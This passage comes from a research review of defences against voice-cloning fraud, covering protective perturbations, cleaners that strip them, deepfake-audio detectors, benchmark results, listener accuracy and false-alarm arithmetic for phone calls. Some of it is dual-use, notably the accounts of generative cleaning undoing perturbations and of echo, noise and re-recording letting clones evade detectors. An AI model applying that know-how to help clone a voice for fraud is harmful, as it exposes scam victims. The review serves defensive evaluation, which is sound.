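In a separate survey, 27 people rated the sound quality of clones made from cleaned recordings, and about three quarters of the ratings were average or better. The participants did not judge whether the clones sounded like the original speakers.

### Perturbations that anticipate cleaning

A defender who expects cleaning can build it into the optimisation. If p stands for the cleaner, the problem becomes to

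minimise cos(E(p(x + d)), E(x)), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The software now searches for a change that still misdirects the speaker encoder E after the cleaner has processed the recording. As with diffusion-based cloners, the gradient can shrink as it passes back through the cleaner's many steps, and computing it takes a lot of memory. The cleaner also adds random noise, so the gradient varies between runs.

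*De-AntiFake* tested two shortcuts for computing gradients through the cleaner, using Attack-VC against the cloner DiffVC. The first runs the full cleaner forwards but computes gradients as if the cleaner had left the audio unchanged, then averages them over as many as 15 random runs. The second computes gradients for only part of the cleaner. Neither produced a perturbation that survived. Even with 15 runs, verification accepted more than 80% of the clones after cleaning. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues used the first shortcut against their own cleaner, and more than 75% of clones passed.

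Unlike real defenders, these defenders knew exactly which cleaner the attacker would use. Their failure is therefore discouraging, but it does not show that the problem is unsolvable, because the first shortcut uses a gradient that is wrong by design and the second ignores part of the cleaner. Better methods from image research do get past diffusion-based cleaning. *De-AntiFake* suggests that defenders could adapt them to speech, where the main obstacle is that a few seconds of audio contain far more numbers than the small images in those experiments.

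### Optimised perturbations and plain noise

*RVCBench* tests how well voice cloning works in poor conditions, including noisy reference recordings, badly formatted text, long passages, compressed output and protective perturbations. It covers 18 openly available cloners, most of them newer than those in the other two studies, with 204 speakers and 14,370 test items. For the perturbation tests, the researchers protected audiobook recordings with SPEC, SafeSpeech, POP or Enkidu. They treat SPEC and SafeSpeech as separate defences because SafeSpeech adds a penalty for audible damage. They computed the SPEC, SafeSpeech and POP perturbations on BERT-VITS2, which is not among the 18 cloners, so the defender did not know the attacker's model.

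The study also tested unoptimised random noise, a control that most studies lack. The acceptance rates below are averages over 16 of the 18 cloners. The quality score, from 1 to 5, is a software prediction of how good the reference recording itself sounds.

| Reference recording | Signal-to-noise ratio | Quality of the recording | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | – | 85% |
| SPEC | 8.1 dB | 1.4 | 39% |
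| SafeSpeech | 9.5 dB | 1.5 | 44% |
| Plain noise | 6.1 dB | 1.4 | 44% |
| Enkidu | 8.1 dB | 1.5 | 61% |
| POP | 17.1 dB | 3.0 | 69% |
| SPEC, then noise suppression | 15.3 dB | 3.2 | 60% |

SPEC more than halved the acceptance rate. Plain noise did almost as well, but the comparison slightly favours it because it had about 25% as much energy as the speech, while SPEC's perturbation had 16%. SPEC's advantage was clearest on some of the best cloners. Verification accepted 64% of CosyVoice's clones with SPEC and 82% with noise. For IndexTTS, it accepted 67% with SPEC and 84% with noise. Noise worked better against F5-TTS, with 16% of clones accepted, compared with 27% for SPEC.

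In Hu and colleagues' test of VoiceCloak, by contrast, a computed perturbation worked far better than random noise of about the same loudness, but they had optimised it against the cloner they were testing. When a perturbation hasn't been optimised against the cloner, much of the protection seems to come from making the recording worse.

SafeSpeech makes recordings sound much worse, with a software-rated quality score of 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale. The software may underrate the quality, since Zhang and colleagues' listeners gave SafeSpeech recordings a middling score for naturalness, but few podcasters would accept either score. POP was the only defence that left tolerable sound, and it gave little protection. It almost completely blocked two cloners, FishSpeech and MOSS-TTSD, but an average of 78% of clones from the other 14 passed.

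Ordinary background noise is an even weaker defence against a robust cloner. When the speech had cafeteria, car, kitchen or similar sounds in the background, acceptance of FishSpeech's clones fell only from 95% to 82%. This suggests that SceneGuard, which relies on such noise, may also offer little protection against robust cloners.

*RVCBench* is unfair to SPEC and POP in one respect, because it tests only zero-shot cloning, while both defences are meant mainly to spoil recordings as training material. The results do not show how well either defence works against a criminal who fine-tunes a model.

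### Why the cleaning results seem to conflict

*RVCBench* also tests whether an attacker can get around SPEC's protection by running the protected recordings through ordinary noise suppression, which removes hiss and background sounds. The paper concludes that this "is generally insufficient for protection evasion". With CosyVoice, for example, the average similarity between the clones and the real speaker was 0.58 for untouched recordings, 0.30 for protected ones and only 0.34 for protected ones after noise suppression. Noise suppression made the protected recordings sound much better, but their own similarity to the originals fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

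The type of cleaning explains part of the apparent conflict with the other two studies. Simple processing also did little in *De-AntiFake*. The large recoveries there came from generative cleaners, which *RVCBench* does not test.

The choice of defence probably matters too. *De-AntiFake* did not test SPEC or SafeSpeech. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues did include SafeSpeech, and their cleaner recovered fewer clones from it than from any other defence they tested. Perturbations of this type may be harder to remove, though they are also louder than most.

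A larger part of the conflict comes from differences in what the papers measure. Noise suppression looks fairly successful when judged by acceptance instead of average similarity, because it raised the share of SPEC clones that passed from 39% to 60%. It also raised the clones' average predicted quality from 2.5 to 3.8, close to the 4.1 for untouched recordings. An attacker trying to get past a verifier only needs a clone that scores above its threshold, even if a clean recording would have produced a better one.

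These figures can be converted to the recovery rate that Abbasihafshejani and colleagues use. Out of 100 clones from SPEC-protected recordings, verification rejected 61 before noise suppression and 40 afterwards. At least 21 of the 61 rejected clones must therefore have passed after noise suppression, a recovery rate of about 34%. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues' specialised cleaner recovered 29% for SafeSpeech, which they present as evidence that the defence is fragile. The two papers used different cloners and thresholds, so the comparison does not show that noise suppression is the better cleaner. However, similar rates can support opposite conclusions, because one paper compares the cleaned result with a perfect clone and the other compares it with no clone at all.

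The results in *De-AntiFake* still differ from those of the larger study after the same conversion. For Attack-VC, the acceptance rates in *De-AntiFake* before and after cleaning imply a recovery rate of at least 72%, but Abbasihafshejani and colleagues measured an average of 16% with the same cleaner against the same defence. Two differences in the set-up probably account for much of this gap.

- **Stricter verification.** Both studies used the verifier ECAPA-TDNN, but the first accepted a clone at a similarity of 0.25 and the second only above 0.419.
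- **Clones that would have failed anyway.** The first study discarded cases in which even the untouched recording gave a clone that both verifiers rejected. The recovery rate in the second has no such filter, and some of its tools are weak imitators. In *RVCBench*, verification accepted only 39% of StyleTTS 2's clones from untouched recordings, and no cleaner can be expected to recover the rest.

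Acceptance and recovery rates can differ widely. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues tested perturbations that anticipate cleaning and report acceptance above 75% and recovery above 20%. If the rates were exactly 75% and 20%, at least 69 of every 100 clones must have passed before any cleaning, so the low recovery rate would mostly reflect a defence that had already failed.

Even the ranking of cleaners changes with the set-up. In *De-AntiFake*, one earlier cleaner made AntiFake clones less likely to pass than no cleaning did. In the larger study, the same cleaner was the best of the existing ones against Attack-VC.

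The evidence against the older defences is strong. Generative cleaning defeats Attack-VC and VoiceGuard in most cases and AntiFake in roughly two thirds or more, at least when the cloner can imitate the speaker from an unprotected recording. The evidence against SPEC and SafeSpeech is weaker. It lacks an experiment that runs a generative cleaner on SPEC-protected speech, uses current cloners and reports how many clones made from untouched recordings pass as the speaker.

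### Old recordings and unprotected ones

Better perturbations would still leave two problems. The first is that a speaker has to choose the perturbation before publishing, while an attacker can choose the cleaner and the cloner years later. A speaker who used Attack-VC in 2020 was relying on it to withstand a cleaner that appeared in 2025. The speaker can replace the published file with a newly protected version, but that does not change the copies other people have already saved. Optimising against known cleaners does not solve this either, because the defender can include only those that exist at the time.

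The second problem is that one unprotected clip is enough to clone a voice. *De-AntiFake* assumes that the attacker cannot record the target and has only protected samples, and the attacker in the study by Abbasihafshejani and colleagues also works from protected speech. An attacker with an unprotected clip has no perturbation to remove. The clip can also be short. In *RVCBench*, clones became much more similar to the speaker as the reference recording lengthened from a few seconds to about 8 to 12 seconds, and improved little after that.

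If someone protects 199 of their 200 online clips, a criminal can still clone their voice from the last one. Finding it and noticing that it clones better only takes some time. For most adults, the unprotected share is far larger because it includes everything they posted before they heard of perturbations. It also includes recordings beyond their control, such as a friend's wedding video, a recorded work meeting or a voicemail greeting. A criminal can also call the target and record the answer. A few stray clips are less useful for fine-tuning, but a family emergency scam does not require fine-tuning.

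Defenders can reply that a protection need not be unbreakable to be useful. Many criminals use whatever cloning product is easiest. If they upload a clip and get a stranger's voice, some will give up or choose another victim. The evidence partly supports this argument. Simple processing often fails to undo a perturbation, and when Xu cloned protected voices with the commercial service ElevenLabs, verification rejected most of the clones.

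The extra effort is smaller than it seems, however. On a single graphics processor, *De-AntiFake*'s cleaner needs about 1.4 seconds for each second of audio, so a ten-second clip takes less than 15 seconds. Criminals usually prepare a clone in advance, so they can wait. Using a finished cleaner may not require the expertise needed to develop one. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues say they will share their code only after reviewing each request, which may slow its spread.

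An attacker with several protected clips can also try each one. If each clip independently had a 16% chance of producing a clone that passes, ten clips would produce at least one success more than 80% of the time. The chances are not independent, because the same defence protects the same voice in every clip, but the speaker's risk is still higher than the average for one clip suggests.

The argument from effort also depends on how protected speakers behave. *De-AntiFake* warns of a "false sense of security". A speaker who posts more because the recordings seem safe could become easier to clone than before. Perturbation makes most sense for someone who would publish the recordings anyway and has few other public recordings, such as a new audiobook narrator.

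## How synthetic-speech detectors work and where they fail

A deepfake detector can catch clones that protective perturbation doesn't prevent, such as one made from an old, unprotected clip. But it has to recognise the output of cloning software that the detector's developers may never have tried.

### One clip through a detector

According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), every current detector first turns an audio clip into features and then classifies them. Researchers used to design these features by hand, for example as compact summaries of the spectrum. Many now take them from a large model trained on a great deal of human speech.

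One such model, XLS-R, learned from 436,000 hours of unlabelled recordings in many languages, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Training hides stretches of a recording, and the model has to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. It therefore learns how natural speech continues from one moment to the next, which also helps to detect speech that continues oddly. XLS-R turns the voicemail's 64,000 samples into about 200 lists of numbers, h₁ to h_T, one for every fiftieth of a second.

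A classifier then reduces these lists to a verdict. In the simplest design, described by Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, the software averages them:

h̄ = (1/T) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T).

It then computes two weighted sums of the numbers in h̄, one for "real" and one for "fake". AASIST, a widely used classifier from 2022, replaces the plain average with two graphs. Each node represents a moment in the clip in one graph and a part of the spectrum in the other, and the model learns how much each node should influence the others. A brief mismatch can then affect the result even if averaging over four seconds would hide it.

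Suppose the two sums are 0.4 for real and 1.8 for fake. The usual conversion to a score between 0 and 1 is

1 / (1 + e^−(1.8 − 0.4)) ≈ 0.80.

A voicemail that scores 0.80 is labelled "synthetic" at a threshold of 0.5 and "human" at a threshold of 0.9. The score alone doesn't give the probability that the voicemail is synthetic, which also depends on how rare clones are and on whether four in five past clips that scored 0.80 were fake.

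Developers train the system on thousands of labelled clips, adjusting the classifier, and often the speech model too, until fakes score high and genuine recordings score low. They do not specify which differences between the two groups the system should use.

### The traces a detector can use

Most of the evidence detectors can use is in the fine structure of the sound, not in the words or delivery. Some generators output stretches of digital silence, which a microphone in a room never records. Others work at a low sampling rate, so the upper frequencies of the file are empty. Singh and colleagues describe faint periodic patterns at high frequencies in speech from MeloTTS, a fast text-to-speech model. They expect speech from Maya1, which generates neural codec codes, to contain rounding errors from those codes instead.

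A detector can also look for features of human speech that are missing from a recording. Breath makes a small pop when it hits a microphone, and human voices creak and waver in ways that generators may smooth out. King points out that a criminal can defeat a detector that relies on pops by adding some to the fake.

Ge and colleagues tested which parts of the spectrum detectors rely on by filtering out one frequency band at a time and measuring how much the equal error rate (EER) rose. They used recordings that mix speech with a background sound, either of which could be fake. The table gives the results for fake speech over a genuine background. One detector used XLS-R, and the other used the feature-extracting part of Whisper, a speech recognition model.

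| Band removed | EER with XLS-R | EER with Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 23.2% |
| 0–0.8 kHz | 32.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.8–2.4 kHz | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| 2.4–4 kHz | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| 4–5.6 kHz | 23.3% | 22.9% |
| 5.6–7.2 kHz | 24.7% | 24.9% |
| 7.2–8 kHz | 22.4% | 28.4% |

The XLS-R detector depended most on the lowest frequency band, which contains the pitch of the voice and some of the main resonances of the mouth and throat, while the Whisper detector depended most on the highest. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* that leading detectors rely on high-frequency traces that compression and noise easily destroy. Ge and colleagues' results support this claim for Whisper, which Cui's team also uses, but not for XLS-R. A conventional phone line damages both kinds of evidence because it cuts off the lowest and highest frequencies.

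Some of the extra errors in the filtering test may come from the unfamiliar sound of the recordings rather than from lost evidence, because a recording with a band missing is unlike anything in the training data. Still, removing a single band never reduced either detector to chance, so both must use more than one part of the spectrum.

### Why low error rates do not carry over

The EERs above 20% in that experiment cover fakes from three sources, on which the detectors performed very differently. Two of Ge and colleagues' sources, the collections MLAAD and ASVspoof 5, had also supplied training material, and on these the study's four detectors had EERs between 2.9% and 9.6%. The third was SoulX-Podcast, a generator of podcast-style dialogue that was absent from the training data. On its fakes, the EERs ranged from 36.7% to 49.5%, and the worst result came from one of two detectors built on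 Qwen2-Audio, a general audio model with seven billion parameters.

The detectors had not been trained on speech from SoulX-Podcast, and its expressive, conversational delivery differs from the neutral reading that dominates training collections. Ge and colleagues suspect that the delivery matters, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the unfamiliar generator.

Detectors can fail on new generators because training rewards any difference that separates the real and synthetic examples in the training set. If most generators in that set leave a ripple at some frequency, a detector can reach a very low error rate by measuring the ripple, and speech from a new generator without it will pass as human. Singh and colleagues found that detectors also differ in which generators they miss. The one they built on Whisper was vulnerable to speech from generators based on language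 models. They report near-perfect results for the product of their own company, UncovAI.

King discusses a remedy called one-class training, in which the model learns a tight description of genuine speech and treats everything else as suspect. This makes the detector less dependent on known fakes, but developers need examples of every kind of genuine speech, or it will flag real people whose speech is unusual.

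Detectors learn some differences between genuine and fake recordings that have little to do with how synthetic speech sounds. ASVspoof 2019 was for years the standard collection for training and testing detectors, and *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) raised the possibility that models trained on it were partly measuring silence. The collection's genuine recordings have longer silences at the beginning and end than its fakes. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), summarising this research, reports that a model given only the length of the opening silence performs well above chance, and that trimming the silence substantially changes the error rates of trained detectors. The organisers of the 2021 ASVspoof challenge secretly included test clips without silences, and the top systems did worse on them.

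The pattern is reversed in another collection, FakeAVCeleb. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) found extra silence at the start of its clips with fake audio, so a detector that had learned the rule from ASVspoof 2019 would be misled there. Silence is partly a real cue, because synthetic speech tends to have shorter and more uniform pauses, but anyone can add half a second of silence to a file. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) tested a component that uses only the length of silences. For one generator in ASVspoof 2019, it produced very strong evidence of fakery where the components that analyse the sound itself had produced little.

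Genuine speech can also cause detectors to fail. In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) argue that most test collections contain only one kind of genuine speech, often clean reading. They propose testing each generator against nine kinds. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 400 models and found severe biases by audio quality, speaker gender and language among models with high overall scores.

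### Eighteen cloners, nine detectors

*RVCBench* shows how much detection depends on which cloning software a criminal uses. The researchers ran nine research detectors, without further training, on 300 genuine recordings and 300 clones from each of the benchmark's 18 cloners, with 200 of the clones using scam scripts. The table groups the cloners by the median EER of the nine detectors.

| Median EER | Cloners |
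|---|---|
| Under 10% | OZSpeech (0.67%), PlayDiffusion, OpenVoice, XTTS-v2, FishSpeech |
| 10–20% | StyleTTS 2, F5-TTS, ZipVoice, IndexTTS |
| 20–30% | MaskGCT, VibeVoice, Higgs Audio |
| Over 30% | GLM-TTS, CosyVoice 2, MGM-Omni, Spark-TTS, MOSS-TTSD, Qwen3-TTS (41.33%) |

With 300 genuine recordings and 300 OZSpeech clones, an EER of 0.67% means about two false alarms and two missed clones, so a user could reasonably act on each verdict. With Qwen3-TTS clones instead, there would be about 124 false alarms and 124 missed clones, compared with 150 of each from tossing a coin. A verdict of either "synthetic" or "human" would be right 59% of the time, so the user would learn little from running the detector.

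Real users would probably do worse than these figures. The EER is measured at the threshold that balances the two errors for that particular cloner, and finding it requires knowing which recordings are fake. A user has one threshold for all callers and does not know which cloner to expect. Results also differed between detectors. For Qwen3-TTS, the middle half of the nine EERs ran from about 29% to 46%, so choosing a good detector reduces the error but still leaves it high.

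Clones that closely resemble the speaker can still be detectable. FishSpeech nearly always passed speaker verification in *RVCBench*'s clean tests, yet the median EER for detecting its clones here was only 8%. But a criminal can choose a cloner whose output both resembles the speaker and is hard to detect, and all 18 cloners are free to download.

### Compressed and disguised audio

Criminals can also process a clone before using it. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that tested detectors against this under unusually strict conditions. The organisers kept all the recordings secret. Teams submitted detectors, which ran on the organisers' computers without internet access and had to classify each clip as real or generated. The clips came from 13 speech generators and 21 sources of genuine audio, including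 podcasts, phone calls, old radio and digitised cassettes.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine clips passed. Guessing would score 0.5. A team from the Politecnico di Milano came first in all three tasks.

| Fakes in the test | Fakes caught | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the generator | 79% | 5% | 0.87 |
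| Compressed, resampled or otherwise processed | 67% | 7% | 0.80 |
| Disguised to evade detection | 39% | 8% | 0.66 |

The organisers disguised the clips in simple ways: they added real car noise or an echo, played the clip through a loudspeaker and recorded it again, or did all three. Judging by the published scores, the Milan detector caught about 58% of the fakes with echo, 42% of those with car noise, 32% of the re-recorded ones and 24% of those with all three. Re-recording adds the marks of a real loudspeaker, room and microphone, which probably cover the generator's own traces. Trapeznikov and colleagues consider re-recording hard to apply on a large scale, but a criminal targeting one family needs only one clip.

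Some processing made fakes easier to catch. When the organisers passed the fakes through two neural codecs, the Milan detector's balanced accuracy rose to 0.92 with Encodec and 0.95 with FocalCodec. This is probably because many generators use similar components to produce their sound. The organisers left the genuine clips unprocessed, so the challenge could not show whether the detector would also flag a real person's voice that had passed through a neural codec.

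Averages over all generators again hid large differences. The Milan detector caught about 99% of the raw fakes from ElevenLabs, but only 47% of those from Zonos and 41% of those from Edge. It also wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine clips from a collection of Arabic speech. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that training data contain too little speech in such languages. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the same detector passed nearly all the Mandarin, Japanese and Russian clips.

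The winning score also took long practice to reach. The Milan team's first submission had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, and no team started above 0.65. Teams could submit up to five times a day and see their accuracy for some of the sources, under anonymous labels. First submissions may have been rough trials, so 0.52 may underestimate what the team could have done without feedback. But a bank or a phone company gets no such feedback, because nobody tells it which callers used cloned voices.

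### The 2026 challenge

The AT-ADD challenge, at the ACM Multimedia 2026 conference, measured how far better training can close the gap. In its speech track, teams could train only on supplied clips from 20 generators. The test set contained 27 kinds of fake speech absent from the training data, two of which were synthetic speech replayed through loudspeakers. The genuine speech included recordings from phones, cars and smart glasses, and the organisers altered about a fifth of all clips, for example by changing the speed or volume.

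Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AT-ADD*, scored the systems by Macro-F1. For each class, real and fake, F1 combines two quantities:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

For the fake class, precision is the share of clips labeled fake that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake clips that the system detects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. About 86% of the test clips were fake, so a program that labeled every clip fake would have had a macro-F1 of roughly 46%.

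A baseline that combined XLS-R with AASIST scored 99.70% on development clips, which came from the same generators as the training data, but 76.73% in the final test. The winning team, WaveShield, scored 90.71%, four points ahead of the second-placed team. It trained three detectors, built on another pre-trained speech model, on clips with added noise, echo, compression and simulated replay, then averaged their outputs. The winning score was 96.10% in a second track, which also covered singing, music and environmental sounds but left out the altered and replayed clips.

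The top five systems in the speech track still missed an average of 27% of the fakes made with BigVGAN, a vocoder that rebuilds a sound wave from a spectrogram. In vocoder-based fakes, the words and timing can come from a real recording, so only the sound wave is artificial. Replayed fakes were the next hardest to detect, and the systems missed 17% of them in one set and 13% in the other.

The top five therefore caught, on average, more than 86% of the fakes from every other generator in the test. These included CosyVoice 2 and Spark-TTS, for which *RVCBench*'s nine detectors had median EERs of 34% and 36%. The comparison is loose because a system can catch more fakes by accepting more false alarms. Several generators that AT-ADD counted as "unseen" also had earlier or smaller relatives in the training set, such as the first CosyVoice and the smallest of three Llasa models. Even so, the result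 suggests that some of the failures in *RVCBench* come from outdated training and not from clones that are impossible to tell from human speech.

### From Deepfake-Eval-2024 to the commercial leaderboards

Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes that people encountered in 2024, collected mostly from social media and services that check suspicious files. According to Singh and colleagues, the collection includes 56.5 hours of audio, and its audio, images and video together span 52 languages. For open audio detectors, AUC (the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine clip) fell by about half compared with earlier benchmarks, which would leave a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Miyachi and Uys (2026) report in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that none of the commercial detectors in the Deepfake-Eval-2024 study, whether for audio, images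 or video, reached 90% accuracy.

Research detectors have improved since then. The AT-ADD results show this most clearly because the systems had the same training clips and the same test. AASIST, which was close to the state of the art in 2022, scored 60%. Adding XLS-R raised this to 77%, and the 2026 winner scored another 14 points higher. Cui and colleagues report an average EER of 1.51% across three older public collections, one of them gathered from real online clips, and their comparison implies about 3.8% for Resemble AI's commercial detector.

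Commercial detectors are difficult to compare because most vendors publish an accuracy of around 99% on their own test sets, according to *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* by Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI. In May 2026, Podonos started a common test. It uses 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine and half from about 25 generators, and Podonos keeps the labels secret. The most complete account of the October results is *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* by Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the company that came first. The table shows a selection of the 28 systems.

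| System | Type | False positive rate | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | Commercial | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| deetech.ai | Commercial | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | Commercial | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | Commercial | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| pellav2 | Commercial, free to download | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Hive | Commercial | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 53.7% | 3.6% |
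| NII AntiDeepfake | Research | 0.4% | 58.6% |
| AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Research | 52.6% | 51.1% |

The best commercial products did far better here than the older research models, but not every commercial product did well. Reality Defender flagged more than half of the genuine clips and declined to judge 17% of the files. The weakest research models were mostly trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes come from systems built in 2018 or earlier. The open pellav2 model did about as well as Pindrop's product, so a detector evidently doesn't have to be secret to work well. NII AntiDeepfake hardly ever flagged a genuine clip but missed most fakes, which suggests a badly set threshold. Its EER, which Podonos does not report, might be much better.

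Several features of the test make the leaders look better than they are. The genuine recordings, half of the test, come from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, which are public collections of clean reading that any developer can train on. Most vendors now run the clips through their own systems and submit the answers, and each sees its score before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has also worked with Resemble AI on another project. Resemble AI also leads a second leaderboard, DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025*, where it identifies 98.9% of fakes but wrongly flags 5.6% of genuine recordings. Its two models at Podonos wrongly flag 0.7% and 2.5%.

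Commercial detection has clearly become much better at recognising clean clips from current generators, but neither leaderboard includes the noise, re-recording and deliberate disguise that defeated the SAFE entrants. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open and three proprietary detectors on a wider range of audio, from 14 collections, and found that many had high EERs on material unlike their training data.

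### How well people do by ear

Without a detector, listeners have to judge a voice themselves. In an experiment by Barrington and colleagues (2025), described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), people correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they heard a clone together with the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. The second figure matters more for a family emergency scam, because a frightened parent is trying to recognize the speaker rather than work out whether the voice is AI-generated.

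Other studies give very different numbers. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Müller and Choong in which listeners recognised current synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as fake in only 37% of cases. These figures count only the fakes, so they depend heavily on how suspicious the listeners are. Someone who called every voice fake would score 100%. The study of the professor's voice gives no reason to think that knowing a voice helps people detect a clone of it. Participants in these experiments also know that some voices may be fake, whereas victims of scam calls usually have no such warning.

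Training sessions can improve people's accuracy, but neither a background in computing nor repeated listening seems to help. Professional experience with voices is not enough either. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for criminal cases. In English, they detected 94% of fully synthetic sentences from YourTTS, an older open model, but only 65% of those from ElevenLabs. In Czech, the language of their casework, they detected 84% and 63%. One examiner classified every genuine Czech sentence correctly but missed most of the fully synthetic ones from ElevenLabs.

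## Detecting a cloned voice during a phone call

Most tests of deepfake detectors use complete audio files. During a phone call, a detector has to classify sound that has passed through a handset and a network, and its warning is useful only if it comes before someone sends money.

### What a phone line does to the evidence

A criminal can feed a cloned voice directly into a phone, by cable or Bluetooth, or play it through a loudspeaker near the microphone. The phone and the network then filter and compress the sound. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors fail on real calls mainly because developers train them on clips that never went through these steps.

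Compression alone can eliminate a more accurate detector's advantage over a simpler one. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built one detector from 36 measurements of each clip and another from four measurements of the vocal tract's lowest main resonance. Before compression, their equal error rates were 9.5% and 17.0%, respectively. On audio compressed with unfamiliar codecs, the rates were 23.5% and 22.9%.

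Compression can also make genuine callers seem fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detection errors increased at lower bitrates. With two neural codecs, DAC and EnCodec, the added errors were mostly genuine speech mistaken for fake. Conventional phone calls do not use neural codecs, but a calling app that adopted one to save bandwidth could cause false alarms about its users.

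Developers can train detectors for these conditions. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, who runs the detection company AI or Not, says in a Michigan Public report (2024) that phone calls, YouTube videos and other formats each leave a different trace, so the company trains its model for each client's use.

Delgado's team at Microsoft compared ways of training a detector to recognise fake voices on phone calls. They recruited 80 people around the world to phone call-centre agents and act out honest and fraudulent calls, with ten text-to-speech tools supplying the fake voices. Adding about 70,000 training clips that the team had sent through actual phone calls improved the detector's results more than adding nearly 480,000 artificially processed ones.

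At a threshold where 1% of genuine recordings raised an alarm, the study's preferred detector caught 88% of the clones fed directly into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. A detector about one ninetieth the size caught 89% of the directly fed clones but did worse on those played through a loudspeaker. This is probably the most realistic published test of detection on calls, but other researchers cannot repeat it because the recordings are private.

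### A few seconds of speech

Those percentages are averages over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to detect a fake voice from the caller's "Hi" in *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*. They trained a small detector on speech with simulated phone compression and missing data packets. Its EER, averaged over clean audio and five levels of degradation, was 3.4% with half a second of speech, 1.5% with one second and 0.4% with two. RawNet2, an older detector that they trained on the same data, had an EER of 21% with half a second.

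With an EER of 0.4%, the detector would catch more than 99% of clones at a false positive rate of 1%, far more than in Microsoft's acted calls. Shi and colleagues simulated the phone line and did not report separate results for unfamiliar generators, which probably explains much of the difference.

An early check may also analyse the wrong voice. In Martinez, a man spoke first, so software that checked only the greeting would probably have labelled the call human. Software that keeps checking can detect a clone later in the call, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In Microsoft's test, the 1% false-alarm rate applies at each of six decision points, so a system that could warn at any of them would wrongly flag between 1% and 6% of genuine callers.

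### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 calls contain a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 90% of the clones but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine calls. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 19,998 false ones, so about one alarm in 223 would be right.

Let r be the share of calls that contain a clone, t the share of clones that the detector catches and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

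r · t / (r · t + (1 − r) · f).

Even a detector that caught every clone would be right in only one of every 201 alarms. Lowering f, the share of genuine calls wrongly flagged, helps much more. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one genuine call in 11,000.

A bank can instead raise r by checking only risky calls. Suppose 10,000 of the million callers ask to send a large sum to a new account, and 50 of the 100 clones are among them. The table compares the options. The numbers are still invented, and the detector is assumed to catch 90% of the clones it checks.

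| Calls checked | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 90 | 19,998 | 1 in 223 |
| All | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Risky only | 2% | 45 | 199 | 1 in 5 |
| Risky only | 0.1% | 45 | 10 | 4 in 5 |

Checking only risky calls makes an alarm far more likely to be correct, but leaves the other 50 clones unchecked. Criminals may also learn which requests trigger a check and split a large payment into smaller ones.

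If the bank checked every call with a detector that caught 88% of clones and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine speech, as in Microsoft's test of directly fed clones, about one alarm in 115 would be right. The top detector on the Podonos benchmark wrongly flagged about 0.1% of clean recordings, which was two or three mistakes in 2,262, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. That test is too small to show whether a detector meets the 0.009% target, because a detector that met it would make only 0.2 mistakes on average. Podonos has also released telephone-compressed versions of its clips, but nobody has yet published results for them.

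A false positive rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a detector that had an EER of 0.21% on familiar data. They kept the same threshold and ran it on In-the-Wild, a collection of speech from online videos. It missed 0.3% of the fakes but flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech as fake. The EER on these clips was only 11.2%, because EER assumes a threshold adjusted to suit the clips being tested.

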